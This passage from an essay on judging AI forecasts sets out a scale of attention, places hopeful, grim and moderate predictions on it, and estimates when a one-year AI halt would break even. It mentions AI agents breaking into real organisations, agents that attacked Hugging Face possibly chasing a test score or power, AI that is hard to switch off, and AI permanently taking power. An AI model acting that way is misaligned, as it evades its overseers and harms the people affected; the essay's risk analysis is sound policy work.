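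Precautions can also outlast their purpose. In the early 1980s, countries around the world banned men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better blood tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, and some countries replaced it with a 12-month wait. Hansson wrote in 2020 that many others had kept the lifetime ban, though it gave no extra protection and reduced the number of donors.

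In July 1974, biologists voluntarily put off some experiments with modified DNA. At a conference in February 1975, they agreed that the dangers were manageable, and then resumed work with safeguards. Anyone who proposes a precaution against AI could similarly set a date for reviewing it and say in advance what evidence would end it. Lifting a precaution may not end the fear, since some campaigners still described genetic modification as largely unknown and potentially disastrous more than 40 years later.

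### A scale of attention

Predictions can merit different amounts of attention, from none at all to immediate action.

| Level | When a claim belongs there | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside | It contradicts established knowledge, or fails the two tests | Nothing, unless new evidence appears |
| Monitor | It is plausible, and people would have time to respond later | Write down the warning signs and check them regularly |
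| Research | An important premise is uncertain, and a study could make it clearer | Pay for the study |
| Prepare | It might happen too fast for people to respond afterwards, and useful measures are cheap or reversible | Put those measures in place |
| Act | It is already happening, or a costly response breaks even on cautious figures | Change laws, budgets or products now |

Parts of the same prediction can belong at different levels. These are our placements for the three examples:

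| Claim | Level |
|---|---|
| Hopeful: AI brings a century of medical progress in 5 to 10 years | Research |
| Grim: AI permanently takes power from humanity by 2070 | Prepare |
| Part of the grim example: AI agents pursue unintended aims on real systems | Act |
| Moderate: AI transforms the economy over decades | Act |
| Moderate: people stay in control of AI | Monitor |

The hopeful prediction merits research because studies could test its most doubtful premises. For example, researchers could compare drug projects that use AI with similar projects that don't, or look for early signs of Alzheimer's disease that would shorten trials. Both would be useful even if powerful AI never arrived. But the evidence is too weak to justify relaxing safety rules or cutting other medical research in the expectation that AI will soon replace it.

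The grim prediction is no better supported as a whole, but it ranks one level higher because the loss would be permanent and might come too quickly to prepare for once it began. Preparation could include independent testers, reliable ways to shut systems down and a legal duty to report incidents. A permanent ban would sacrifice far more, so it needs a stronger case. AI agents have already broken into real organisations, so companies should act on that danger now, whatever they believe about AI in 2070.

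The first moderate claim merits action because people are already changing how they work. Employers can train staff to check what AI produces, and governments can measure its effects on jobs. Both measures help whether AI spreads slowly or quickly. But a government that relies on the claim that people will stay in control may do too little if the claim is wrong, so officials should watch for signs that it is wrong, such as an AI system that developers struggle to switch off.

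Critics could change several of these placements by changing one judgement.

| If a critic believes that… | Then… |
|---|---|
| The agents that attacked Hugging Face were seeking power, not a better test score | The full grim prediction moves from "prepare" towards "act" |
| No available safeguard would reduce the danger much | The grim prediction moves down to "research" until somebody finds a better one, or up to "act" if the critic favours a halt |
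| Drug companies will pay for the studies and faster trials themselves | The hopeful prediction moves down to "monitor" for governments, because public money would change little |
| Regulators can't keep up with AI that masters hard tests within months | The claim that people stay in control moves from "monitor" to "research" |

Whether to halt AI development for a year is a closer decision. Suppose a halt would delay cures by a year and so cause 665,000 deaths on average, and count a permanent loss of power as if it killed all 8 billion people alive today. That overstates Carlsmith's outcome, which people might survive, but it leaves out everyone not yet born. If researchers used the year to remove 1% of the danger, the halt would prevent as many deaths as it caused, on average, if the probability of a permanent loss of power were 0.8% (665,000 ÷ 80 million). If they removed only 0.1%, that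 probability would have to be 8.3%, slightly above the 8% that Carlsmith's figures imply once very capable AI exists. The case for a halt therefore depends heavily on what researchers could achieve in the extra year, and its supporters should say what that is.
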